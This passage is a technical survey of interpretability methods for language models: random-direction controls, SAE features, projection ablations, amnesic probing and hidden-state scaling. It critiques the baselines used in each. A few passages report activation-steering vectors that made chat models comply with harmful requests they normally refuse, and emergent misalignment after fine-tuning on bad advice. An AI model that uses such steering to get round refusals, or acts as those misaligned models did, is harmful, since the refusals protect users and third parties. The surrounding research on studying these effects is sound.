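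It makes sense that SAE errors behave more like realistic variation than isotropic noise, which is unpredictable by construction. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the hidden state can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90 per cent of its norm. The errors are therefore systematic, as Gurnee suspected, but they do about as much damage as one would expect from a disturbance that follows the spread of real states.

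Lee and Heimersheim added the decoder directions of SAE features that were inactive in the passage. For every type of SAE, these directions had more influence than isotropic noise. Whether they also had more influence than the covariance-matched mixture depended on the type of SAE and on its L0, the average number of features active at once. SAEs with a lower L0 had more influential directions.

That could mean that sparser dictionaries find more important features. But Daniel Lee (2024), in a longer account of the same experiments, points out that low-L0 directions may just lie closer to the axes along which hidden states vary most. This is quite plausible, because a dictionary that rebuilds a state from 20 features instead of 100 needs each feature to account for more of the variation. Covariance matching gives the control vectors a realistic spread on average, but a particular feature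 may still lie much closer to those axes than the average control vector does.

In the comparison at an L0 of roughly 30, features from plain end-to-end SAEs had the least effect of the three types tested. This is surprising because end-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's next-token predictions, so one would expect them to find the directions that matter most to the output. Features from a variant that also learns to reproduce later hidden states had more effect, but at short lengths they still had less than those of an ordinary SAE.

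When Lee and Heimersheim stretched an error vector from an end-to-end SAE, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. Training for small changes in the output seems to have pushed the errors into directions to which the model is less sensitive. Lee suspects that plain end-to-end SAEs use space outside the usual range of hidden states, which would also make their feature directions more isotropic and therefore weaker.

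All of these comparisons use KL divergence averaged over many tokens. An average can hide the shape of the individual curves, and Lee and Heimersheim report that the pattern was less clear in those curves.

### Building states out of SAE features

A feature direction could be correct and still look weak when tested alone, if the model's response depends on which features occur together. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested combinations by replacing the active features in a real state with others at the same activation values. One method picked the replacements at random. Another matched them to the original features by how often each is active. The most elaborate also copied the angles between the strongest feature and the rest.

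They then moved real states of GPT-2-small towards these synthetic ones, just before the second layer, and recorded where the late-layer distance rose most steeply. Each path had 100 steps. Each step had a length of 0.5 in one version and covered 1 per cent of the distance to the target in the other.

| Target of the push | Steepest step, fixed length | Steepest step, share of distance |
|---|---|---|
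| Real state | 41.2 | 51.7 |
| Synthetic, matched frequency and angles | 43.5 | 55.7 |
| Synthetic, matched frequency only | 49.9 | 57.1 |
| Synthetic, random features | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| Covariance-matched random point | 52.5 | 64.9 |

With fixed steps, the elaborate recipe comes close to real states and the simple ones don't. Giglemiani and colleagues take this as evidence that a hidden state is more than a bag of SAE features. The second column weakens the argument, because the random recipe does as well as the elaborate one there. Much of the elaborate recipe's advantage came from producing targets closer to the starting state. In both columns, however, every recipe beats covariance-matched random points, so the features do carry some information about how the model responds. (These directions all contain the subtraction that Lee and Heimersheim objected to.)

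A second experiment started from the synthetic states instead of moving towards them. Giglemiani and colleagues pushed each one towards a random point and noted when the late-layer distance passed a threshold. Real states had the flattest plateaus. States from the elaborate recipe had plateaus about as weak as those of random points, and states that matched only frequency had the weakest. Reconstruction error contributed little to the gap. These recipes don't reproduce whatever makes GPT-2 stable around its own states, possibly because they ignore which features tend to occur together. The study covers one layer of one small model and edits only the last token.

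### Contrastive vectors break through early

In 2026, researchers repeated the test on larger models, adding directions whose meaning they had chosen in advance. They computed contrastive vectors for English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female, using thirty matched prompts per class. A pair might contain "The sun rises in the" and its Mandarin equivalent. They tested the English-to-Mandarin vector on Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B, and showed results for the other two vectors on Gemma.

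For each contrast, they took ten new prompts from the first class and rotated the last token's hidden state towards the second class, keeping its length constant. They did this at layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and at layer 7 in Qwen, the earliest layers for which they had SAEs. They measured the response as the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed states at the second-to-last layer. For comparison, they rotated the same states towards ten of the SAE features most active on each prompt, and along differences between the states of random web texts. These differences are Lee and Heimersheim's mixtures of real states, so the experiment used the corrected baseline.

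In every combination shown, the contrastive vectors left the plateau at much smaller angles than SAE features or random directions did. SAE features behaved like random directions in most cases. Choosing the features at random from the dictionary made little difference, as did choosing features typical of the opposite class, such as Mandarin features for an English prompt.

The result held when the researchers added vectors without fixing the length, and when they measured KL divergence or cosine distance instead. It also held when they moved the disturbance in Gemma from layer 2 to layer 8, although the plateaus were weaker there. In Qwen, the text output began to change at about the angle where the late-layer response to the language vector began to rise sharply, and the share of Mandarin tokens peaked at around 80 per cent near 20 degrees.

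The researchers describe these results as preliminary, and three contrasts are too few to support a general claim about concepts. The comparison also has a problem similar to the one in the 2024 baseline. The English-to-Mandarin vector is the Mandarin mean minus the English mean, and the researchers applied it to English prompts, so it removes something the state contains while adding something it lacks. The SAE rotations they describe only turned states towards features. In Lindsey's experiment, removing an active feature had a much larger effect than doubling it, even though both move the state equally far, so removal could account for part of the contrastive vector's advantage.

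The vector's effect may also depend on where it leads. Mandarin prompts populate a region of the model's hidden states, and the vector points towards that region, whereas a difference between two unrelated web texts doesn't point from an English prompt to anywhere in particular. Rotating ordinary prose along the Python-to-Haskell vector would help separate the two explanations. The unusual effect should persist if it comes from marking a feature, but mostly disappear if it comes from leading to a neighbouring region.

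The finding that SAE features look like random directions is harder to dismiss, because it agrees with some of Lee and Heimersheim's comparisons and because the features typical of Mandarin did no better. It is evidence against the idea that each decoder direction is a unit of the model's computation. Several features together could still make up such a unit. Mandarin, for example, might be spread over dozens of narrower features. The finding also doesn't establish how well SAE features steer generated text, because steering experiments usually apply larger vectors at many tokens.

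### Does a strong response mean a meaningful direction?

All of these tests assume that a direction with an unusually large effect must mean something to the model. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, made the assumption explicit and searched for such directions without naming a concept first. In simplified form, they looked for a vector $\theta$ of fixed length $R$ that solves

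$$\max_{\|\theta\| = R} \; \sum_t \left\| h_t^{\text{late}}(\theta) - h_t^{\text{late}}(0) \right\|^p,$$

where $t$ runs over token positions and a larger $p$ concentrates the change on a few of them. The vector enters at an early layer and the search maximises the change at a later one. Different random starting points lead to different solutions.

With this method, a vector trained on a single arithmetic prompt raised Qwen-1.8B's accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11 to 63 per cent by making the model write out its reasoning. Of the vectors trained on a single harmful request that Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses, some made the model comply and others made it treat the request as part of a fantasy game. Random vectors of the same length usually led only to rephrasings, if they changed anything.

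But most of the 32 vectors in that second search also just rephrased the refusal. They all came from a search for the largest possible change in late hidden states, so a large internal change doesn't guarantee a new behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that some high-impact directions are meaningful, but it gives much weaker support for assuming that any particular high-impact direction is.

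Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, report a more awkward result. They started from contrastive vectors for sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, and asked how the model responds when the steering vector $v$ changes slightly. Their loss $L(v)$ is the average of $-\log p(y)$, where $y$ is a first token that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which they call the steering Hessian, measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its main part is

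$$G = \alpha^2\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[ J^\top \left(\operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\right) J \right],$$

where $J$ gives the change in the logits per unit change in the hidden state. For a small change $\delta$ in the steering vector at $\alpha = 1$, the logits change by $\Delta z = J\delta$, and $\delta^\top G\, \delta$ is the average of $\text{Var}_p(\Delta z)$. Half of that variance is the KL divergence for small disturbances. So where this part dominates, the "sharp" directions are the ones along which a tiny extra push changes the next-token probabilities most.

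Azizi and colleagues estimated the 15 sharpest directions from 12 prompts and steered with only the part of the contrastive vector that lies along them. They tested three layers in each of three models. The table gives the share of inputs they counted as steered the wrong way, as a range across the three layers.

| Model | Sentiment | Sycophancy | Toxicity | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69–77% | 53–96% | 69–100% | 97–99% |
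| Llama-3.1-8B | 76–88% | 99–100% | 90–97% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 60–75% | 76–88% | 80–89% | 61–72% |

They conclude that the sharp directions reverse the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions. Their random control makes that hard to accept as it stands, because random vectors also got reversal rates of 60 to 86 per cent in most conditions, and 19 of the 36 rates for sharp directions are no higher than 86 per cent. The scoring may explain the high random rates. By the formula they give, an input counts as reversed if the steered model ranks the undesired token above the desired one, even if the model already did so without steering. The near-total rates for Llama on sycophancy and refusal stand out from the control, but Mistral's rates on refusal do not.

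The stronger evidence comes from removing the sharp part, which improved generated text in all 25 conditions tested. The sharp part holds only 1 to 5 per cent of the contrastive vector's squared length, though this is more than the 0.4 per cent or so that 15 random directions would hold. Qwen refused 78 per cent of harmful requests without steering and as few as 36 per cent with a contrastive vector meant to strengthen refusal. With the sharp part removed from that vector, it refused 88 to 98 per cent. Reversing the sign of the faulty vector worked less well than removing its sharp part. Azizi and colleagues also reversed the sharp part to make Qwen comply with harmful requests, but only 2 per cent of replies complied fully, and another 40 per cent were partial and incoherent.

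They therefore interpret sharp directions as noise that later layers amplify strongly, but in ways that vary from input to input. This is compatible with Mack and Turner's successes because the steering Hessian describes very small changes around an already steered state, averaged over prompts. Mack and Turner's search uses a vector long enough to reach a different mode of behaviour, and it can settle on one that works for a single prompt. The plateau experiments resemble the search more closely, because they measure how far a state must move before the response rises sharply. A direction with a steep initial slope may not be the shortest path to a plateau's edge.

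Azizi and colleagues found almost no overlap between the 15 sharpest directions and the 15 directions along which hidden states vary most, so high sensitivity isn't merely high variance. Later layers can therefore amplify even a covariance-matched control more or less strongly than the tested vector.

### Neurons as an alternative to SAE directions

MLP neurons provide another set of candidate directions, since each neuron computes one number and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed, so a learned dictionary may be unnecessary. They set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP sub-networks. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

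Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute. For the sparsity figure, the natural control is a random rotation of the neurons' coordinates. The rotated coordinates would be roughly normally distributed, and the largest 7.8 per cent would still hold about 38 per cent of the squared length, so some concentration appears in any set of axes. The figure is evidence that neurons are special only to the extent that keeping the same share of rotated coordinates does more damage than keeping that share of neurons.

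It also varies a good deal between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell with size from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, still well above the 7.8 per cent in Qwen. The number of neurons needed per token rose with size, and was about twenty times as high in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

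## Projecting out a language direction, and projecting out random subspaces

Setting a neuron to zero removes the vector it writes to the residual stream. Projection removes the component along any direction the experimenter picks, whether or not a neuron writes to it. If a behavior stops once a direction is removed, the behavior presumably depended on that direction. Adding the direction can't show this, even if it produces the behavior. But the inference from projection depends on how much was removed and whether the model could recover the information.

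### What a projection takes away

Removing a unit direction $u$ from a state $h$ subtracts the state's component along it, $u(u^\top h)$. The state $(3, 4)$ has coordinate 3 along the first axis, so removing that axis leaves $(0, 4)$. The state has lost 9 of its 25 units of squared length, or 36 per cent, and has turned by 37 degrees. In general, a projection that removes a fraction $f$ of the squared length turns the state by an angle $\theta$ with

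$$\sin^2\theta = f.$$

When the experimenter removes several directions at once, the columns of $U$ must be perpendicular, or subtracting the projections can leave part of the state in the subspace being removed. Suppose two unit directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and the state is exactly $u_1$. Subtracting its projection onto each direction gives $u_1 - u_1 - 0.8\,u_2 = -0.8\,u_2$, but the result should be zero because the state lies entirely in that subspace.

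The experimenter also has to choose what to put in place of the removed part. The plain formula sets it to zero. The alternative sets it to its average $\mu$ over a dataset:

$$h' = h - UU^\top(h - \mu).$$

Zero can be an extreme value for a coordinate. If the coordinate averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, setting it to zero puts it ten standard deviations from its mean, and any damage may come from how unusual the resulting state is. Setting the coordinate to its mean instead removes only what distinguishes this text from others, but the result then depends on which texts were used to compute the mean.

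The experimenter can project out the subspace at one layer or at every layer. Projecting at every layer prevents later blocks from restoring what was removed, but it disturbs the model much more because it also deletes anything else those blocks write to the subspace.

### Equal dimensions, unequal doses

The usual control removes a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, $k$. In a model whose states have $d$ dimensions, this subspace holds on average only $k/d$ of a state's squared length. Ten random dimensions out of 4,096 hold 0.24 per cent, and removing them turns the state by about 3 degrees. GPT-2-small's output barely changed until its states had turned by about 40 degrees, and turning a state that far with a random projection would require removing about 317 of its 768 dimensions, so it is unsurprising when removing ten random dimensions does nothing.

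A subspace fitted to data can hold far more of a vector's squared length than a random subspace of the same size. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took maths problems translated into eleven languages and computed the difference between the hidden states for the same problem in two languages. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, a 100-dimensional subspace fitted to these differences held 74.0 per cent of their squared length on new problems. A random 100-dimensional subspace held 2.8 per cent, which matches the expected share, $k/d = 100/3{,}584$. A random subspace would need about 2,650 dimensions to hold as much as the fitted one.

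A harder control used the directions along which hidden states vary most, computed without language labels. In two of the four models, at the layers where the language subspaces did worst, ten of these directions held more of the translation differences than a ten-dimensional subspace built from the average state for each language. Removing the unlabelled directions also greatly reduced a language classifier's accuracy in the three models where removing the language subspace did so. Removing random subspaces left its accuracy at 100 per cent, so the random control alone would have made the language subspace look special.

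The same weakness affects a more dramatic result in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), which studied why a model fine-tuned on narrow bad advice starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Projecting out an eight-dimensional subspace throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while projecting out a random subspace of equal rank changed nothing. But eight random dimensions out of 5,120 hold only about 0.16 per cent of a state's squared length. Nadaf acknowledges that matching the rank does not match the size of the intervention, and tested only one random subspace. The projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have hindered learning more broadly.

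Using a single random subspace as the control is risky. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes an experiment that swaps the contents of a subspace between two runs. Three random subspaces at the same layer had success rates ranging from 0.02 to 0.57, so the choice of subspace could determine whether the tested direction did better or worse than the control.

A better control is to measure the length of the component that the projection deletes at each token and disturb the state by the same length in another direction. Subtracting a random vector of that length turns the state by a similar angle. If the projection removes 20 per cent of the squared length, it turns the state by 27 degrees and the random vector turns it by 24. However, the random vector makes the state longer, while the projection makes it shorter.

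*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) used controls of this kind. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, which assigns each vocabulary token a direction at each layer, based on how small changes in the hidden state affect the model's chance of producing that token now or later. The researchers projected out the ten most active of these directions at every token position over a band of layers, excluding those for words the model was likely to produce next. This sharply reduced the language of experience in Claude models' replies when they narrated their stream of consciousness. The controls damped the hidden states by the same length at each layer and token, but along other directions, such as SAE decoder directions or hidden states from unrelated text, and left the replies near the baseline.

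Another option is to take the control subspace from directions the model uses heavily. *H-Probes* (2026) compares removing a subspace for hierarchical structure with removing control subspaces of equal dimension. These controls are increasingly demanding, ranging from a random subspace to the main axes of variation on the tokens that name the hierarchy. When zeroing SAE features, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) matched random features to the targets by how often and how strongly they were active. However, demanding controls may contain the property under test. If removing the main axes of variation does as much damage as removing the language subspace, the damage may not be specific to language, or both subspaces may contain language information.

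Experimenters can also match the change in output, for instance by adjusting both removals until they cause the same average KL divergence on ordinary text, and then compare them on the behaviour of interest. This avoids having to choose which length to match, but the divergence can no longer serve as evidence because the experimenter has made it equal.

Another approach is to compare how a single removal affects different predictions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a model tracks the length of a line of text. Removing the character-count subspace at a single early layer had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. General damage from an oversized edit should have affected other tokens too. Line breaks could simply be more fragile than other predictions, but the researchers also removed a random subspace of equal dimension, which helps to check for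 that.

### Adding and removing a language axis

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, both added and projected out the same direction. The study covers seven models with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Granite families, and about 1.32 million generated texts. For each layer, Srivastav collected hidden states from 10,000 or 20,000 pairs of translated sentences, subtracted their overall mean, and computed 150 principal axes. The language axis $a$ is the one on which the two languages lie furthest apart relative to their spread. Steering adds

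$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta\, a,$$

where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the languages along the axis, so $\alpha = 1$ moves a typical English state to the typical Chinese position. Each edit applied to one layer at a time.

Steering along the axis at layer 18 of the 2-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, with $\alpha = 5$, made English prompts produce text with 99.4 per cent Chinese characters, compared with 2.7 per cent for random vectors of the same length. Steering in the other direction reduced the Chinese share from 89.0 to 0.1 per cent, while random vectors reduced it only to 86.6. All four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters switched language completely in both directions at some layer and strength, though the best layers differed between models. Srivastav tested only selected layers of the largest Qwen.

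Switching the language sometimes harmed the model's other abilities. On 200 science questions, moderate steering made the small Qwen reason in Chinese 98 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell from 92.0 to 80.5 per cent. Most of the loss came from formatting, since accuracy was 92.5 per cent among the 174 replies with a valid final answer. Under strong steering, the model always produced Chinese but never gave a valid answer.

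Random vectors also pushed some of the larger Qwen models substantially towards English, though less than the language axis did. This complicates another of Srivastav's findings, that steering towards English was easier in all eight comparisons involving English. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen, 82.5 per cent of attempts to steer towards English succeeded without repetitive text, against 6.6 per cent of attempts to steer towards Chinese. Part of that gap may arise because disturbed models fall back on English whatever the vector. The switch to Chinese is better evidence that the axis itself affects language, because general disturbance pushes models towards English.

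Srivastav projected the language axis out of the small Qwen's state on Chinese prompts. Removing it at early and middle layers left the output close to the baseline of 89.0 per cent Chinese, but removing it at layer 24, the last, lowered this to 17.6 per cent. The projection result has no random control, because Srivastav used random vectors only for addition. A random projection would have been a weak control, since one random direction in 2,048 dimensions holds 0.05 per cent of the state's squared length and removing it turns the state by little more than one degree. Removing another principal axis of similar variance would have been more informative, as would adding a random vector as long as the component removed at layer 24. Adding that vector would also have tested whether any disturbance of that size at the last layer sends the model back to English.

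The projection is also less independent of the steering than it looks. It sets the coordinate to the mean over both languages, halfway between them, which for a typical Chinese state is the same edit as steering towards English with $\alpha = 0.5$. The projection may therefore have failed at middle layers because the edit was too weak, as steering at layer 18 nearly eliminated Chinese at $\alpha = 2$, four times the strength. Near the end of the network, $\alpha = 0.5$ can be enough. In one of Srivastav's examples, steering with that strength at layer 24 made the model answer an English prompt in Chinese. No blocks follow that layer, so the edit acts almost directly on the scores of English and Chinese tokens. The result suggests that the axis separates the two vocabularies at the output, but it is weak evidence about where in the network the language was determined.

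Srivastav describes the axis as a useful part of a broader representation, and interprets the shift under ablation as a fallback to English rather than proof that the model strictly needs the axis.

Projection can also improve a score for the wrong reason. Earlier researchers had proposed that language-specific variation in the middle layers interferes with reasoning and that removing it should help. Punglia and colleagues tested 37 versions of this intervention on Qwen2.5-7B. Most weakened a language subspace in the middle layers and strengthened it near the output.

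| Intervention | Correct | In the requested language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Highest accuracy (10 dimensions) | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| Highest share with both (1 dimension) | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The most accurate version gave fewer answers that were both correct and in the right language. The version that did best on this combined measure gained 1.6 points, but some of that gain may be luck, because it was the best of 37 versions tested on 250 problems in eleven languages. Punglia and colleagues then left the hidden states unchanged and switched the prompt's worked examples and answer cue to Chinese. On problems in nine other languages, accuracy rose by 3.4 points and the share of answers in the problem's language fell by 95 points. An accuracy gain after projection is therefore poor evidence that the removed directions had interfered with reasoning.

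### Encoded information and used information

Researchers used projection to study language models well before the current methods. In the late 2010s, many trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property such as part of speech from a model's hidden states. A successful probe shows that the states encode the property, but the model may not use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing whether the model uses a property by erasing it from the hidden states and checking whether the predictions change.

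They studied BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Their method trains a linear classifier for the property, projects out the directions it relies on, and trains a new classifier on what remains. It repeats this until the new classifier does barely better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's output layer then predicts the words from the resulting states. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. With no removal, BERT got 94 per cent of the words right, an easy task because the words were in its input.

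| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
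| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, yet removing that information did not reduce the model's performance. Removing coarse part of speech reduced it by 32 points. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage from removal, so how easily a probe could read a property from the states did not indicate how much the model used it.

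The random control was more demanding here than in most recent work, because the method removed so many directions. A random subspace of 264 dimensions out of 768 holds, on average, 34 per cent of a vector's squared length. For dependency labels the control is uninformative, because removing any 738 dimensions leaves almost nothing. In another experiment, with the word masked from BERT, the method removed 820 directions for dependency labels, more than the space has, and both the method's removal and the random one gave an accuracy of 4.67 per cent.

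The pattern of errors is more convincing than the totals. Removing coarse part of speech from masked words reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78 to 4 per cent, and on determiners (words like "the") from 82 to 17 per cent. The random control left them at 73 and 84 per cent. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 per cent. The new predictions included "rotate" in place of "and" and "say" in place of "of". A model that has lost part-of-speech information should make this kind of mistake, but there is no obvious reason why an edit that was merely too large would cause it.

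Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed too much. They gave the model the correct labels back and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97 per cent for coarse part of speech but only to 74 for dependency labels, so that removal had destroyed other things as well. (Retraining can repair some unrelated damage too, which makes a full recovery weaker evidence than it seems.)

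The choice of removal method can change the conclusion. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that random projections hurt the main task more than the original method did in two of three cases. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, such a result gives no evidence that the model uses the property. This did not happen with two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection works from the average state for each label, while LEACE blocks linear prediction of the property and changes the states as little as possible.

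### Why a removal may change nothing

Removing information from a layer can have little effect if the model has already used it. Elazar and colleagues erased information about phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer, and suggested that the model had already used it by then. When they erased it at earlier layers, with the words masked, the damage was greatest at layers 5 and 7 for the start of a phrase and at layer 6 for the end, although the damage for the start was small even at those layers.

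The information may also exist in several copies. Punglia and colleagues tested language classifiers on states from which they had projected out a language subspace. In three of the four models, classifiers trained on the original states fell to between 24 and 36 per cent accuracy. But new classifiers trained on the projected states stayed above 99.7 per cent at every layer, rank and strength, so much of the information about language remained outside the subspace. These results don't show whether the model could use that information. Its later layers resemble the old classifiers in that they can't retrain on the projected states, but they may already use some of the other copies.

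Later layers can restore what a projection removes. In BERT, with the words visible, Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech at one of the first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers above. These probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than a probe on the unedited layer, compared with 17 to 46 points when the removal was in the upper half of the network. The projection removed only what a linear classifier could detect, and the word itself was probably still recoverable, so later layers could compute its part of speech again. But higher probe accuracy doesn't prove that BERT used the restored information.

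*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a more direct test. The researchers used prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, such as identifying a country as China. They split the direction for that country into a part built from Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder, then swapped the remainder for that of another country. The answer changed to fit the new country on 28 per cent of 90 prompts. When they also held the lens coordinates for the original concept at their unedited values, this fell to 6 per cent. Most of the effect therefore depended on later layers rebuilding the concept from the remainder. The same technique could help explain why an ablation has no effect. If the output changes only when the experimenter also stops later layers from restoring what was removed, the model was compensating.

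Or the model may use the direction, but for a different task. In the same paper, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and swapped the lens direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language. When they swapped Spanish for French, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The Spanish direction was active in all of these tasks, and an experimenter who looked only at the continuations would have concluded that the model did not use it.

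## Scaling the hidden state of the final token

Scaling multiplies a hidden state by a positive number $s$, which changes its length but not its direction, unlike projection, which changes the direction. Experimenters often scale the hidden state of the prompt's last token, because the model uses that token's final state to compute the logits for the next token.

### What the multiplication changes

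Let $h$ be the last token's state after some layer, and let $F_1, F_2, \dots$ be the attention and MLP blocks that follow. Each block normalises its input, so $F_1(sh) = F_1(h)$, and the scaled state after the first block is

$$sh + F_1(h) = s\left(h + \tfrac{1}{s}F_1(h)\right).$$

The second block normalises this sum too, so it computes its update from $h + F_1(h)/s$. The same step works for every later block. After $k$ blocks the state is $s\,g_k$, where

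$$g_0 = h, \qquad g_k = g_{k-1} + \tfrac{1}{s}F_k(g_{k-1}).$$

The final normalisation removes the factor $s$, so scaling a state by $s$ is equivalent to dividing every later update to that token by $s$.

Suppose the state $h$ is $(3, 0)$ and a later block adds $(0, 3)$, giving $(3, 3)$, which is at 45 degrees to the first axis. Scaling $h$ by $s = 2$ before the addition gives $(6, 3)$, at about 27 degrees, and scaling it by $s = 1/2$ gives $(1.5, 3)$, at about 63 degrees. If $s$ is very large, the later updates hardly matter and the model predicts almost directly from $h$. If $s$ is tiny, the sum contains almost nothing of $h$, although the first block after the scaling still computes its usual update from $h$.

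Scaling multiplies every feature in the state by the same factor, so it can't reveal which concept the state holds. It can show that the prediction depends on the balance between the state at that layer and what later layers add. A null result is harder to interpret. If the later update is perpendicular to the state and doesn't itself change, doubling the state turns their sum by at most 19.5 degrees. GPT-2-small barely responded to turns of up to about 40 degrees towards random points, so it might not respond to this one either.

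Scaling can have a much larger effect when a later block partly erases the state. Adding $(-4, 1)$ to $(3, 0)$ gives $(-1, 1)$, but adding it to the doubled state gives $(2, 1)$, which is 108 degrees away. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that on a few maths problems, most layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, apart from the earliest, wrote updates that pointed partly against the state. Around the middle, the updates began to reinforce the state and became much smaller relative to it, until the last few layers. Doubling the state should therefore matter more in the first half.

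Hidden states in trained models already grow with depth, which is a gradual version of this intervention. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple model of this growth, in which each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, so the sum after $L$ layers has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. After 16 layers the length is about 4. Doubling it gives about 8, the length expected after 64 layers, so the next update is as small relative to the state as it would be at that depth.

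### Scaling around the final normalisation

Scaling between the last block and the final normalisation has no effect, because no later update remains to reweight. Scaling after the normalisation multiplies every logit by $s$, assuming the output layer has no added constants:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s z_i}}{\sum_j e^{s z_j}}.$$

This is the formula for sampling at temperature $1/s$, the usual setting for making a model's word choice more or less random. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, $s = 2$ changes them to 0.988 and 0.012, and $s = 1/2$ changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. The tokens keep the same ranking, so a model that always picks the most likely token produces the same text.

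### A scaling control in a multilingual study

Wang and Koehn (2026), in *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, used scaling as a control for SAE steering meant to improve Gemma-3-12B's answers to multiple-choice questions in languages other than English. For each language, they built a steering vector $v$ from the three SAE features whose activation differed most from the average over the other languages. The control replaced $v$ with the hidden state $h$, which gives $(1 + \alpha)h$.

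The SAE edit raised average accuracy from 54.5 to 65.8 per cent on XCOPA (choosing a cause or effect), from 45.6 to 49.8 on XNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and from 54.8 to 62.6 on PAWS-X (recognising paraphrases). Scaling left accuracy near the baseline on all three. Wang and Koehn conclude that scaling alone does not reproduce the gains.

However, they edited only the last prompt token, at the output of the model's 48th and final layer. Only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after that point, so scaling there could not have changed the answers, whether or not the model is sensitive to scale. On PAWS-X, accuracy fell from 54.78 to 54.75 per cent, a net loss of three correct answers in 10,000, presumably from numerical rounding.

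The location also changes what the SAE result means. Let $w$ be the difference between the output vectors for the labels "A" and "B", with the normalisation's learned constants included. The unedited model chooses A when $w \cdot h > 0$. After steering, it chooses A when

$$w \cdot h + \alpha\, w \cdot v > 0.$$

The vector $v$ and the strength $\alpha$ are the same for every question in a given language, so the edit shifts every comparison by the same amount. On the two tasks with two options, the edit can raise accuracy only by correcting a general preference for one label. The baselines on those tasks were not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which is consistent with such a preference. Wang and Koehn correctly argue that a change in the language of the replies can't explain the gains, since the labels are fixed, but this doesn't rule out a change in label preference.

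A scaling control at layer 6 would have been more informative. SAE steering at that layer improved XCOPA validation accuracy by 13.9 points, compared with 13.4 at the last layer, and scaling the hidden state there could change the relative weight of the updates from the many later blocks.

### Architectures that break the rule

The derivation requires every block to normalise its input and add its update to a single stream. Even then, it is approximate, because normalisation adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. This constant matters when the state's norm is very small.

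The original transformer and BERT normalise after each addition instead of before each block. The next block receives the scaled state directly, and the following normalisation resets the length, so the factor affects the balance only once. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes several newer designs. Peri-Norm also normalises each block's output, which doesn't affect the derivation. Hyper-Connections split the residual stream into several parallel streams, so scaling one of them also changes its weight relative to the others. Attention Residuals let layers combine earlier outputs using learned weights, so a layer can draw on outputs that the experimenter has not scaled.

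Some models have no normalisation to remove the scaling factor. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the division in GPT-2's LayerNorm with division by a fixed number, one normalisation step at a time, and fine-tuned the model. Doubling a state in such a model doubles the part of the next block's input that depends on that state. Scaling the state after the last block, which has no effect in ordinary GPT-2, acts much like changing the temperature.

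### Scaling compared with rotation

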